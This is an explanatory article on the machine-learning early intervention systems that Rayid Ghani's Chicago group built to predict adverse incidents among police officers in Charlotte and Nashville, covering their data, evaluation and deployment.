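# Rayid Ghani's work on early intervention systems for police officers

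## Early intervention before 2015 and how the Charlotte project began

Police departments use early intervention systems (EISs) to identify officers who may need training, counselling or other support before serious harm occurs. Most of those in use in the United States are threshold systems, in which software counts the complaints, uses of force and similar incidents on each officer's record and flags the officer once a count passes a fixed limit. A flag is a notice that a supervisor should review the officer, not a finding of misconduct.

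In 2015 Rayid Ghani, a data scientist who directed the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy (DSaPP), began working with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department (CMPD) in North Carolina to replace its threshold system. The group used machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases, to predict which officers would have an adverse incident in the coming year. An incident is adverse if internal affairs, the part of a department that investigates its own officers, finds the officer at fault by upholding a complaint, ruling that the officer could have prevented an accident or injury, or judging a use of force, pursuit or search unjustified. The Metropolitan Nashville Police Department (MNPD) joined in 2016, and researchers from the project founded a company to sell the approach elsewhere.

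### What the systems are for and where they came from

*Police Early Intervention Systems* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2018) divides an early intervention system (EIS) into four parts: performance indicators, a procedure for selecting officers, an intervention, and monitoring afterwards. Departments generally keep these systems separate from discipline, partly because the signs that an officer is in trouble are often things a department cannot punish, such as complaints that internal affairs did not sustain or uses of force that stayed within policy.

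*Building Better Early Intervention Systems* (Police Chief Magazine, 2016), written by CMPD and DSaPP staff, describes a case from Charlotte. The department's system flagged an officer whose incidents kept ending in injuries. A supervisor reviewed the records, concluded that the officer used force at the right times but performed takedowns badly, and sent the officer back to the academy for a refresher course. Injuries from the officer's arrests then fell sharply. This is a single case chosen by the department, but it fairly illustrates how flagging, review and intervention are supposed to work together.

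Police departments began building early intervention systems, then called early warning systems, in the 1970s. *Who Is Guarding the Guardians?* (1981), a report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, described several. In Oakland, California, staff read every arrest report each day, picked out those in which someone had resisted or attacked an officer, and entered them on punch cards. New York kept a file on every member of the force, containing complaints, firearms reports, sick leave and off-duty jobs. The department set no numerical threshold for a review, and the clerks who updated the files took worrying ones to a sergeant.

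The Commission also looked at departments that had the records and did nothing with them. In Houston's force of almost 3,000, it counted 573 officers with two or more complaints in the two years to June 1979. One officer drew 12 civilian complaints, including five for excessive force and one over a fatal shooting, and the Commission's staff found no indication that anyone had noticed the pattern. The Commission recommended that every department set up a system to identify "violence-prone officers" early.

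Progress was slow until the 1990s. After Los Angeles officers beat Rodney King in 1991, an independent commission named 44 "problem officers" whom the department could have identified from its own files, according to *Police Accountability* (2000), a guide for city managers that the criminologists Samuel Walker and Geoffrey Alpert wrote for ICMA. The Justice Department then added legal pressure through consent decrees, which are legal settlements meant to correct unlawful policing. Most of its decrees with police departments require an EIS.

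More agencies then adopted early intervention systems. In a study for the National Institute of Justice (2001), Walker, Alpert and Dennis Kenney found that 27 percent of the agencies they surveyed that served at least 50,000 people had one. By 2007, 40 percent of such agencies had one, as did 65 percent of departments with 250 or more officers, according to Worden and colleagues' analysis of a federal survey.

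### Charlotte's thresholds and the case against them

CMPD, which had about 1,800 officers, built its own EIS in 2005. (A magazine account dates the department's flagging of officers to 2001.) Its leaders chose these limits:

- 2 accidents in 180 days
- 2 injuries in 180 days
- 2 pursuits in 180 days
- 3 complaints in 180 days
- 3 uses of force in 90 days
- 5 of any of these incidents in 180 days

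Most accounts imply that an officer's third use of force triggered a flag, but some suggest it took a fourth. The system then notified the officer's commanders, and a supervisor decided whether the officer needed training, counselling or some other intervention. Several other departments adopted the Charlotte design. Kerr Putney, the Charlotte chief, said of the thresholds, "It was an educated guess, but it was a guess nonetheless" (Mother Jones, *How Science Could Help Prevent Police Shootings*, 2016).

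The most common complaint Ghani's group heard in Charlotte was that the limits ignored where and when an officer worked. Carton, Helsby and colleagues point out in the project's main technical paper, *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (2016), that an officer on the midnight shift in a high-crime area faced the same limits as one who worked mornings in the business district. Suppose the night officer makes 60 arrests in 90 days and uses force in three of them, while the day officer makes eight and uses force in two. The system would flag only the night officer, even though the day officer used force in one out of four arrests and the night officer in one out of 20.

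Some departments had tried to correct for this. They compared officers with others on the same beat, flagged the top 5 percent, or divided uses of force by arrests. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are more sophisticated but object that they adjust for only one or two factors. The systems also leave out most of an officer's history. For example, a limit based on the past 180 days doesn't account for a suspension from four years ago.

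The group also had practical objections. At least one vendor had hard-coded its thresholds, so a department had to pay to change them. And because the limits were simple and visible, an officer with two uses of force in the past 80 days could avoid a third that the situation called for, or not report it. There is little evidence of such gaming, and Police Chief Magazine cites only the suspicions of "multiple departments". The proposed remedy, a formula too complex for officers to game, would also be hard for them to understand. Carton and colleagues acknowledged this and listed balancing transparency against resistance to gaming as future work.

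Their last objection seems the strongest. A threshold only sorts officers into flagged and not flagged. If it flags 300 officers and the department has the staff to review 60 properly, a supervisor can't tell from the output where to begin. A risk score estimates how likely each officer is to have an adverse incident, so the department can rank its officers and work down the list as far as its resources allow. It can also look to the lowest-risk officers when choosing partners or finding good practice to teach.

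In most departments, the threshold count is only a screen, and a supervisor reviews each alert. In Los Angeles, supervisors dealt with 748 alerts over four months in 2012 and 2013 and closed 70 percent of them with no action. These reviews take supervisors' time, and officers resent them. Putney said that Charlotte's officers felt accused when they had done nothing wrong. In a typical year, by the project's own account, CMPD's thresholds flagged hundreds of officers who had no adverse incident and missed dozens who did.

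### Whether the older systems worked

The early results looked very good. In the National Institute of Justice study, the average number of complaints against officers fell within a year after an intervention, by 67 percent in Minneapolis and 62 percent in New Orleans. In Miami-Dade, the share of selected officers with no use-of-force reports rose from 4 percent before the intervention to 50 percent after it.

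Walker, Alpert and Kenney attached serious caveats to these figures. All three departments were tightening discipline generally at the time, so the study could not isolate the effect of the EIS. It also could not show whether officers had cut back on desirable police work. An officer who stops fewer cars will draw fewer complaints, even if the officer's conduct has not improved.

Worden and colleagues add a statistical problem, regression to the mean. Departments select officers just after a bad stretch, and because complaints arrive partly by chance, the next stretch will usually look better whether or not anyone has counselled the officer. The researchers report that in one large agency, a small group of officers accounted for a large share of the complaints every year, but the members of that group mostly changed from year to year. This counts against the idea of a stable set of "problem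 officers". It also supports looking further back than 90 or 180 days, as Ghani's group wanted to do.

By Worden and colleagues' count, researchers had evaluated only six agencies' systems, and the best of those studies was also the discouraging one. It examined a four-day training course that 118 officers at a large department in the north-eastern United States had taken by mid-2000. The researchers matched each trainee with an officer who had not been selected for the course but had the same sex, race, academy class and number of past complaints. Complaints and uses of force fell in both groups, but no further among the trainees. Arrests also fell in both groups, and fell further among the trainees. The course therefore had no measurable benefit, and the larger drop in arrests was a modest version of the side effect that people had worried about. Worden and colleagues call the findings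 credible but "hardly definitive", which seems right for one course in one department.

None of this evidence favours thresholds, but it does not clearly favour better prediction either. The north-eastern study found problems with what happened to officers after they were selected, and a more accurate list does not improve a course that does not work. The Council on Criminal Justice, a policy think tank, rates threshold systems as poor predictors compared with statistical models, but allows that threshold systems may still do better at reducing misconduct. Carton and colleagues acknowledged that prediction would matter only if someone could design interventions that prevent the incidents.

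### The White House meeting and the summer of 2015

Ghani's background was outside policing. He had worked at the consulting firm Accenture on predicting the closing prices of eBay auctions, and was chief data scientist for Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. In April 2015 he joined more than a dozen police chiefs and officials at a meeting across the street from the White House, one of a series the administration had called on police abuses. According to Mother Jones, Ghani thought the departments were using too little of their data, and he offered to find a better way to identify officers at risk if the chiefs gave him everything they had on their officers.

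Charlotte accepted, on condition that its officers stayed anonymous. It had a large central data warehouse and about 15 years of records. There had also been two recent police shootings there. The work became part of the Police Data Initiative, a White House programme that grew out of Obama's Task Force on 21st Century Policing and worked with 21 jurisdictions on open data and accountability.

Four students, Samuel Carton, Kenneth Joseph, Ayesha Mahmud and Youngsoo Park, built much of the first model as fellows of Data Science for Social Good, a 14-week summer programme that Ghani ran in Chicago. Joe Walsh of DSaPP was their technical mentor and Lauren Haynes managed the project. Jennifer Helsby, a postdoctoral fellow at the centre, also co-wrote the paper. The main figures at CMPD were Crystal Cody, who managed technology projects, and Captain Estella Patterson of the professional standards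 unit. The fellows went to Charlotte, interviewed commanders and internal affairs staff, rode along on patrol, and met a group of officers who had volunteered to advise them. Officers told them that burnout, trouble at home and repeated exposure to distressing calls led to mistakes, and the fellows looked for signs of that stress in the data.

In their post that summer, the fellows described a fairly modest aim of making CMPD's flags more accurate by including officers' past behaviour and working conditions. They hoped that better use of the time spent supporting officers would eventually reduce harmful encounters with the public. Ghani described a similar plan in the University of Chicago's *Using data science to confront policing challenges* (2016), which was to give each officer a risk score and pass the scores to departments "so they can then work on interventions to prevent these incidents".

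In NPR's *Can Big Data Help Head Off Police Misconduct?* (2016), Ghani contrasted the project with existing systems, which he said wait for something bad to happen and can then only punish. That is a little unfair, since Charlotte's thresholds already led to training and counselling, and the case of the botched takedowns came from the old system. The project offered a new way to choose officers for intervention. In the same interview, Ghani warned that where complaining about the police is hard, the records include complaints only from the most determined people, and predictions based on those records will repeat the bias.

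Worden and colleagues think that the aim of early intervention shifted. Older systems were meant to detect patterns of troubling behaviour, including behaviour that broke no rule. A prediction model needs a definite outcome, and the Chicago group chose single events in which internal affairs had found fault. An officer in a dangerous posting may well have one such event without any pattern of troubling behaviour, while another may be persistently abrasive and never have a complaint sustained. On this view, the Charlotte model could predict these events accurately and still be predicting the wrong outcome.

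### The terms used to judge a prediction

Take an invented department of 100 officers, of whom 10 will have an adverse incident next year. (The true rate in Charlotte was 8 to 9 percent.) An EIS flags 20 of them, and a year later the count looks like this:

| | Adverse incident | No adverse incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

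Precision is the share of flagged officers who go on to have an adverse incident, here 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of officers with an adverse incident whom the system flagged, here 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. The false positive rate is the share of officers without an adverse incident whom the system flagged, here 14 out of 90, or about 16 percent. Accuracy is a poor guide when incidents are this rare, because a system that flagged nobody would classify 90 of the 100 officers correctly but miss all 10 who had an incident.

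Raising precision tends to lower recall. If the department can review only 10 officers, chooses those with the highest risk scores, and finds that four of them have an incident, precision rises to 40 percent and recall drops to 40 percent. Each department has to decide which result is better by weighing the burden of a review against the harm of missing an officer.

Ghani's group settled on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that a computer derives from past records, leading to an estimate of risk. The first question might be whether the officer had a sustained complaint in the last three years and, if so, the next might be whether the officer's arrests have recently jumped. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in the records used to build it. A random forest therefore uses many trees, each built on a random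 part of the data, and averages their estimates into one score per officer.

To test how well such scores would have worked, the group used temporal validation, which means building a model on data up to a certain date and comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards. They first used the records as they stood on 31 December 2009 to predict which officers would have an adverse incident in 2010, then moved the date forward a year at a time and repeated the test through 2014. If they had split the records at random, the model could have used facts from 2013 to predict incidents in 2011, and the results would probably have looked better than anything a department could get in practice.

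## The 2016 model and its comparison with Charlotte's thresholds

Carton and colleagues had the model make a prediction about the following year for every officer on active duty on a given date. They chose a one-year window because of their discussions with CMPD and because adverse incidents are rare. A window of a month or two would have contained very few examples to learn from.

### The records

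CMPD gave the group almost all the data it collected in running the department. The largest set was 14 million dispatch records, which the department creates whenever it sends an officer to a scene or an officer reports an action. CMPD also provided records of 1.6 million traffic stops and 350,000 arrests, 1.4 million training records, 651,000 records of off-duty security work, and 20,000 internal affairs records going back to 2002. The group added public surveys of conditions in Charlotte's neighbourhoods.

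The department withheld all free text to protect officers' privacy, so the group could see that an officer had used force and how internal affairs had ruled, but had no account of what happened. Much of the remaining data was imprecise. Officers entered traffic and pedestrian stops themselves, often during or after a busy shift, so times and places were approximate. The group therefore added up events over longer periods and larger areas.

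### Internal affairs rulings as the outcome

The model counts any ruling of fault as an adverse incident, apart from minor internal complaints such as misuse of sick leave, so a preventable scrape in a patrol car counts the same as an unjustified shooting. The milder incidents are probably more common. In a post after the first summer's work, Carton, Joseph and colleagues reported that most adverse incidents in Charlotte were preventable accidents or injuries to officers. They also wrote that they had left out traffic accidents, so it is unclear which accidents they meant, but the 2016 paper does count preventable vehicle accidents. A model trained on this outcome may predict crashes and injuries more than excessive force.

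A related worry in the post was that different kinds of incident may have different warning signs, so grouping them could make a model less accurate. By August 2016 DSaPP was working on separate predictions for particular kinds of incident, according to Police Chief Magazine. The group also published its code, *police eis*, which lets each department choose its own definition.

The rulings themselves may be wrong or biased. Carton and colleagues assumed that internal affairs records "reasonably represent the true distribution" of incidents and fault, but gave several reasons to doubt this. Many departments screen complaints before recording them. Officers do not always report what they have done, although CMPD punishes those it catches failing to do so. The police decide nearly all of these cases without an outside agency. The same Chicago centre, the Center for Data Science and Public Policy,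 later studied San Francisco's police and wrote in *SFPD EIS* (2018) that a system has nothing to learn from if the department never finds its officers at fault.

Accuracy figures cannot reveal this kind of bias, because the group tested the model against the same rulings it had learned from. Suppose internal affairs upheld complaints against night-shift officers and dismissed identical complaints against day-shift officers. A model that gave every night-shift officer a higher score would repeat the bias, and its measured accuracy would improve as a result.

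### The features and the choice of model

The group turned the records into 432 features, or values describing each officer. Many were counts, such as arrests or uses of force over the past one, three and 15 years. Some covered calls that the researchers thought were likely to cause stress, including those involving suicide, domestic violence, young children, gangs or drugs. Others recorded training hours, education, race, height, weight and time on the force.

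Two kinds of feature addressed the main complaints about Charlotte's thresholds. One compared an officer's counts with the average for the same division and beat, so that an officer in a violent area would not look dangerous merely for being busy. The other detected sudden changes, such as a jump in arrests over the past six months. The group also included the old system's thresholds as inputs, so the new model could use any information they contained.

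The researchers tried four main types of model. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates officers who had an incident from those who did not. AdaBoost builds a series of simple models, each giving more weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong. The fourth type was the random forest, and a forest of 50 trees did best.

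The group compared the models by temporal validation, which is a sound way to test predictions. But the police magazine's account indicates that the group used the same test years to choose the method and to estimate its accuracy. When many models are compared, the best score is usually due a little to luck, so the estimate of the chosen model's accuracy is likely to be slightly too high.

### Which features mattered

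An officer's internal affairs history was the strongest predictor. Officers whom internal affairs had repeatedly found at fault were likely to be found at fault again. Neighbourhood features were also predictive, including the amount of vacant land and the rate of calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line.

Officers in CMPD's focus group had said that suicide calls wore people down, and in the model, officers who had answered more of them were at higher risk. Joe Walsh, the research team's technical mentor, said in WFAE's *Big Data And Bad Cops* (2016) that recent domestic violence calls, especially those involving children, were also associated with higher risk. The researchers described these findings as correlations. Officers who take many such calls may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and no one had tested whether keeping them off these calls would lower their risk.

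Walsh also told the Charlotte radio station that the group had seen no evidence that an officer's race predicted adverse incidents. Determining whether the model wrongly flags officers of one race more often than others requires a separate audit.

A random forest's feature importances do not show whether a high value of a feature raises or lowers the risk. To find out, the group generated 100,000 imaginary officers, drawing each feature at random from its range in the data. They sorted these officers into 50 bins by the value of one feature and compared the average risk score in the first and last bins. For uses of force during traffic stops over 15 years, the score jumped at about seven. The method is a reasonable first look, but drawing features independently produces some impossible people, such as a first-year officer with 15 years of incidents, and the model's scores for them mean little.

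The system also listed the main reasons for each officer's score, so a supervisor might, for instance, refer an officer who had answered many suicide calls to an employee assistance programme. The researchers illustrated this with five officers and reported that CMPD found the reasons convincing, which they took as a sign that the approach was valid. But all five officers went on to have an adverse incident. It would have been a harder test to show supervisors the reasons for officers who did not, who made up most of the list.

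### The comparison with the old system

The paper's main result covers 1,509 officers, of whom 83 had an adverse incident. The first five rows below are counts from the paper, and the rest are derived from them.

| | Thresholds | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 667 | 475 |
| Flagged, with an adverse incident | 43 | 48 |
| Flagged, without one | 624 | 427 |
| Not flagged, with an adverse incident | 40 | 35 |
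| Not flagged, without one | 802 | 999 |
| Precision | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Recall | 52% | 58% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 30% |
| Adverse officers expected if flagging the same number at random | 37 | 26 |

The thresholds flagged 667 officers, 43 of whom had an incident, for a precision of 6.4 percent. The forest flagged 475, 48 of whom had an incident, for a precision of 10.1 percent. Since 83 officers had an incident, recall was 52 percent for the thresholds and 58 percent for the forest. Of the 1,426 officers without an incident, the thresholds flagged 624 and the forest 427, for false positive rates of 44 and 30 percent. The headline claims of 12 percent more true positives and 32 percent fewer false positives refer to the increase from 43 to 48 and the decrease from 624 to 427.

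The last row is the most informative about the old system. Since 5.5 percent of the officers had an adverse incident, choosing 667 officers at random would have caught about 37 who had one. The thresholds caught 43, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing 475 at random would have caught about 26, and the forest caught 48, which is well beyond what chance would explain.

The 12 percent figure therefore understates the model's advantage, because the forest caught more officers while flagging 192 fewer. If CMPD had cut its old list to 475 by removing names at random, it would have kept about 31 of its 43 correct flags, and the forest made over 50 percent more than that.

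In absolute terms, the random forest was still weak. It flagged nearly a third of the force, nine out of ten of the flagged officers had no adverse incident, and it missed 35 of the 83 officers who did. The paper does not explain the choice to flag 475 officers. A department with a ranked list can review far fewer, and a CMPD captain reviews only the top 5 percent, according to the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *The Evolution of Early Intervention Systems (EIS)* (2024). Precision should be higher near the top of the list, but reviewing fewer officers means missing more of those who have adverse incidents.

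It is also unclear how much of the gain required 432 features. The researchers built a simpler logistic regression using only an officer's age, sex, race, years of experience and days since the last adverse incident, but their results table compares the forest only with the thresholds. Because past findings of fault were the strongest predictors, the simpler model might have done nearly as well as the forest. The San Francisco study offers some evidence that better thresholds would not have been enough. There the group used the data to set the triggers and limits, and the resulting system did about as badly as the existing one.

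The paper has some slips that could mislead a reader. Its introduction describes the 32 percent fall in false positives as a fall in false negatives, meaning missed officers. The number of missed officers fell from 40 to 35, a drop of 12.5 percent, but the paper gives it as 8 percent.

A larger discrepancy is in the share of officers with an adverse incident, which is 8 to 9 percent a year in the paper's text but 5.5 percent in the table. Unfinished investigations might explain the gap. Internal affairs cases in San Francisco took about 12 months to close, and if Charlotte's were as slow, some incidents from 2014 would have had no ruling when the group's data ended in mid-2015. This is a guess, and it is unclear from the paper whether the table covers one test year or combines several.

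### The other published figures

People on the project and journalists covering it gave several other comparisons. The 2015 post used an earlier model with about 300 features and a two-year window. WFAE's figures came from Walsh in August 2016. *Police Project Update* (Mitchum, Genova and Taylor, 2017) followed a second summer of work on the Charlotte model. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017), which Ghani co-wrote, cites the 2016 paper for the project. NationSwell's undated article *Can Big Data Prevent Unnecessary Police Shootings?* gave another pair of figures.

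*Early Intervention Systems* (Helsby, Carton and colleagues, 2018), the group's journal article, reported a much larger gain. Chicago Booth Review's *Machine learning can improve police departments' early-intervention systems* (2021) summarised that article but gave a slightly different second figure.

| Source | Officers correctly flagged | Officers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues, 2015 post | 75 more | 180 fewer |
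| Carton and colleagues, 2016 paper | +12% | −32% |
| WFAE | +15% | about −30% |
| Mitchum and colleagues | +10 to 20% | −50% or more |
| Hager and colleagues | +10 to 20% | −50 to 60% |
| NationSwell | +15% | about −50% |
| Helsby and colleagues | +75% | −20% |
| Chicago Booth Review | +75% | −22% |

Some of this spread may come from the choice of cut-off, since accuracy depends, as WFAE noted, on how high an officer must score before the system raises a flag. But raising the cut-off normally loses correct flags along with wrong ones, so it cannot easily explain how wrong flags fell by half without a similar drop in correct flags. A better model after the second summer could explain the figures from Mitchum and colleagues, and might also explain the similar figures from Hager and colleagues, who give no source for them.

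The 75 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 2016 counts. It would mean catching 75 of the 83 officers instead of 43, a recall of about 90 percent, while still making fewer false accusations than the thresholds. Changing the cut-off could not achieve that without a far better model. The journal article probably used a different test, with other years, another definition of an adverse incident or a longer window, on which the thresholds did worse. The percentages in its abstract are described as preliminary and given without counts.

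The 2015 post shows how much the results depend on how the test is set up. Its gain of 75 officers is almost as large as the total of 83 who had an adverse incident in the 2016 table, so the two tests cannot have counted the same thing. All the comparisons favour the new model, but the 12 and 32 percent figures are the ones to rely on because they come with the counts needed to check them.

In San Francisco, the group compared the systems more clearly by holding the number of flags equal. Its model found two to three times as many officers who went on to have an adverse incident as the existing programme did. In a separate comparison over the same months, 41 of the model's 250 alerts were correct (16.4 percent), against 57 of the existing programme's 658 (8.6 percent).

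A field trial in Charlotte could have settled much of this, but DSaPP does not appear to have published the result. CMPD stopped sharing data in mid-2015, and DSaPP predicted which officers would have an adverse incident over the next 12 months. The trial ran from June 2015 to May 2016 according to the police magazine, and from July 2015 to June 2016 according to the technical paper. The researchers could not have tuned the model to the outcomes, because they had not happened yet. In 2016 the University of Chicago still described the predictions as needing a field test. Kerr Putney, the Charlotte chief, told WFAE that August that the early results had eased his initial scepticism, but that he would not build a new system on the formula until he had confidence in it.

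### Predicting which calls go wrong

The group also experimented with predicting which individual dispatches would end in an adverse incident. A dispatcher might use such a prediction to send a different officer. Walsh gave the example of a suicide call where the officer one minute away has already handled a suicide that shift, and another officer, a minute and a half away, has not.

Only about one dispatch in 10,000 ends in an adverse incident, too few for a model to learn from easily. So the researchers took all 929 dispatches they could link to an adverse incident and added 8,361 others chosen at random, so that adverse dispatches made up 10 percent of the sample. They trained a random forest on the earlier dispatches and tested it on those after 2013.

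They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The forest scored 0.478, compared with 0.18 for guessing. A system that flagged every dispatch in the sample would also score 0.18, because its precision would be 10 percent and its recall 100 percent.

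The result is a poor guide to how the model would perform in real dispatching, as the researchers warned. If precision and recall were both 47.8 percent, then in 1,000 dispatches from the sample, 100 of them adverse, the model would catch 48 of the adverse ones and raise about 52 false alarms among the other 900, a false positive rate of 5.8 percent. In 10,000 ordinary dispatches, only one would be adverse. The model would have about an even chance of catching it, but at the same false positive rate it would also raise about 580 false alarms. Precision would fall from 47.8 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

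The experiment also found that the call mattered more than the officer. The model did about as well with only the features of the dispatch, such as its type and priority, as it did with all 359 features, and it did no better than chance without the dispatch features. Travel time was the strongest predictor, with longer journeys carrying more risk. Calls that officers had started themselves and calls later in a shift were also riskier.

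Carton and colleagues read this as evidence that the immediate situation outweighs an officer's long-term record. That may be right, but some of the features look suspect. One of the codes linked to higher risk meant "officer involved", and another meant that the responding officer had reported the event. CMPD creates a dispatch record when an officer reports an action, so if an officer crashed a car and radioed it in, the model might have predicted the crash from a record created after it happened. Travel time might also be linked to risk simply because a longer drive gives an officer more time to have an accident, and preventable accidents count as adverse.

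## Deployment in Nashville and Charlotte, 2016 to 2018

In the summer of 2016, a new team of fellows in Chicago tested whether the method would work outside Charlotte by applying it to records from the Metropolitan Nashville Police Department (MNPD). Mitchum and colleagues reported that the best model, a variation on the random forest, flagged 30 percent of the force, including 80 percent of the officers who went on to have an adverse incident. Choosing 30 percent of the force at random would have included about 30 percent of those officers. In the 2016 paper, Charlotte's random forest flagged a similar share of officers, including 58 percent of those who went on to have an adverse incident.

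The two figures are hard to compare because the models probably did not predict the same thing. *Human Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville*, by Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues, reports that in Nashville the group began by predicting any finding against an officer, down to minor uniform violations. Such violations are easier to predict than an unjustified use of force if the same officers commit them repeatedly. Mitchum and colleagues also gave no counts for Nashville, so the model's precision there is unknown.

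*Deploying Machine Learning Models for Public Policy* (Ackermann, Walsh and colleagues, 2018) describes running the same code in Nashville and Charlotte, although the two departments stored their data differently. The fellows had designed a common database layout so that the software could move between departments.

The group gave MNPD a list of the highest-risk officers, and the department soon sent letters to those officers and their supervisors with the result and the specific factors behind each score. Producing new scores still required Matt Morley, a civilian employee, to write code and run the calculations, Morley told Bloomberg News for *Cities Turn to Software to Predict When Police Will Go Rogue* (2020).

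The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department hired the Chicago centre to turn the prototype into a working system and put it into use in November 2017. The group's posts differ on which city deployed it first. In early 2018, Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues wrote in *Tech Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville* that Nashville had started using the system the previous autumn but that Charlotte was the first "to fully deploy it", in November. Soon after, in a post on human lessons, they wrote that Nashville had deployed it first and Charlotte second, "this month". That may refer to the Charlotte department's presentation of the system to reporters at about that time. Nashville was probably the first to use the predictions, and Charlotte the first to make them part of daily work.

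### Keeping the model reliable

In *Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville, Part 1*, Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues argued that a model can do well on old data and still fail in practice. They gave the example of Netflix, which paid $1 million for a better way to recommend films but never used the winning model because it was too complex and too hard to update. They had found little written guidance on deployment and were surprised by several of the problems they ran into.

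When CMPD asked what would happen if it stopped using a particular source of data, the group reran the model without it. Precision among the top 100 officers stayed the same, but many of the names changed. Two runs of the same model on the same data also produced quite different lists, so the missing data was not the cause.

The cause was the randomness built into the forest, which gives an officer slightly different scores in two runs on identical records. Where many officers have nearly the same score, those small differences determine who makes the list. Adding trees reduces the random variation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of trees. The best forest in the 2016 paper had 50 trees. Naveed and colleagues found that they needed at least 10,000, 200 times as many, which would cut the variation by a factor of about 14. Even then, the lists from two runs shared only a little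 over 90 percent of their officers, so up to ten places on a list of 100 still depended on chance.

The group took this as a sign that the prediction problem was hard. If precision stays the same, it makes no difference to the department which borderline officers are flagged, but an officer might reasonably object to being reviewed when a second run of the program would not have flagged them. Logistic regression would have avoided this inconsistency, since it gives the same answer each time, and it was the most accurate method in a couple of the test periods. But random forests and a similar method called extra trees usually had the highest precision in the top 100, and the group wanted a model that did well across many periods rather than one that did well by chance in a single year.

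Other failures came from the data. Some of the department's tables stopped updating, and nobody noticed until the model began to give strange results about two months later. The group then added a daily check that each table had updated with the right number of rows. CMPD also changed how it stored use-of-force records, including old ones, so a model built on the earlier version might misread them. To catch such changes, the group added a checksum, a number that is calculated from a set of records and changes if they do.

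Another automatic check compares one day's list with the next using the Jaccard similarity, the number of officers on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 100 share 90 names, 110 officers appear on at least one list, and the similarity is 90 ÷ 110, or 82 percent. Supervisors would lose confidence in a list that changed completely overnight, and a list that never changed would also be suspicious, since officers join, leave and move to new duties. The system therefore sends a warning if the similarity is unusually high or low by past standards.

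The group found one mistake only by checking its totals with CMPD. Neighbouring police forces used Charlotte's computer system to record arrests and other activity, but not for internal affairs. The data therefore included their officers, who could never have a recorded adverse incident and whom CMPD could not have counselled anyway. Naveed and colleagues wrote that most of the errors they found, including this one, meant that the system worked better than expected. That is plausible for precision, because every officer flagged from another force was bound to count as a false alarm. It is less clear for the false positive rate, because officers from other forces who were easy to leave unflagged would have made that rate look better than it was.

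### When a correct model looks wrong

Suppose 30 of the 100 officers on a list would have an adverse incident without intervention. If counselling and training prevent 15 of those incidents, measured precision will be 15 percent. If they prevent all 30, it will be zero, even though the model identified those officers correctly. Measured precision could therefore fall after launch because the model has become less accurate or because the department is preventing more incidents.

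The same problem can affect later versions of the model. CMPD feeds the results of its reviews back into the system, and if counselling keeps an officer out of trouble, the records show no incident for that officer. A new model that can't account for the counselling may learn that similar officers are low risk. Naveed and colleagues thought this was a minor issue in the historical data because there had been so few interventions.

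Robert Dawkins of Safe Coalition NC, a police accountability group, discussed the system in WCCB Charlotte's *CMPD Using New Data Analytics System to Predict Officer Behavior*. He supported it but did not know how the police would measure its success, since success means preventing incidents that would otherwise have happened.

The Chicago group's answer was to measure the interventions separately. One plan was to compare officers just inside the top 5 percent, whom the department would review, with officers just outside it, who should be almost identical in risk. This is a good design, but Charlotte's department is small for it. It has about 1,900 officers, so the top 5 percent is 95 people. If the group compared the 20 officers on each side of the line, and a fifth of them would normally have an incident, about four on each side would have one without any intervention. An intervention that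 halved the risk would reduce the number among the reviewed officers to two, a difference that could easily be chance. The group would have needed to combine results from several years or departments.

### Choosing what supervisors see

The group at first gave departments a risk score for each officer, then replaced it with a rank. People tended to read a score of 0.5 as a 50 percent chance of an incident, but the group had built the model to order officers by risk, not to estimate each probability accurately. An officer's score could also change a lot while their rank stayed the same. A drawback of ranks is that some officers are always in the top 5 percent, even if the force becomes much safer.

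CMPD also wanted to know about officers whose risk ranking had jumped, for example from the bottom third to the top third, because a sudden change might point to a new problem. The group added a function that lists the largest jumps, so that a department can divide its reviews between these officers and those ranked highest.

The number of officers to review depended on staff time. At one point CMPD's old thresholds flagged nearly two-thirds of its officers in a year. Under the new policy, all flags went first to one supervisor at headquarters, who would start by reviewing 5 percent of officers each month.

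As expected, the shorter list seems to have been more accurate. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) report a precision of 28 percent for the top 100 officers in a police model that the Chicago centre deployed in November 2017. They do not name the department, but the date matches Charlotte. Precision was 10 percent in the 2016 paper, with 475 officers flagged. But if 8 to 9 percent of 1,900 officers have an adverse incident in a year, that is about 160 people, and a list that correctly names 28 of them misses more than 130. Saleiro and colleagues also call the 2016 pilot that preceded the launch "successful", but give no figures for it.

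In Nashville, MNPD found that the system was flagging too many officers who went on to commit minor violations and too few who committed major ones, so the group rebuilt it to predict incidents serious enough to lead to dismissal or a suspension of several days. This partly answers the objection that the original outcome treated a scraped patrol car like an unjustified shooting. But serious incidents are rarer, so the model has fewer examples to learn from, and what it predicts now depends on how severely the department punishes officers. MNPD also started with 100 flags a couple of times a year and was moving towards a smaller number every week.

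### Supervisors' judgement and responsibility for the system

Naveed and colleagues designed their early intervention system to learn from supervisors, which they had never seen another such system do. If a supervisor declines to intervene with a flagged officer and the officer has no incident, the system gives more weight to that supervisor's judgement and less to the model. It also gives more weight to a supervisor who picks out an officer the model did not flag, if that officer then has an incident. Supervisors can dispute the reasons for a flag and add a note about what the model has missed.

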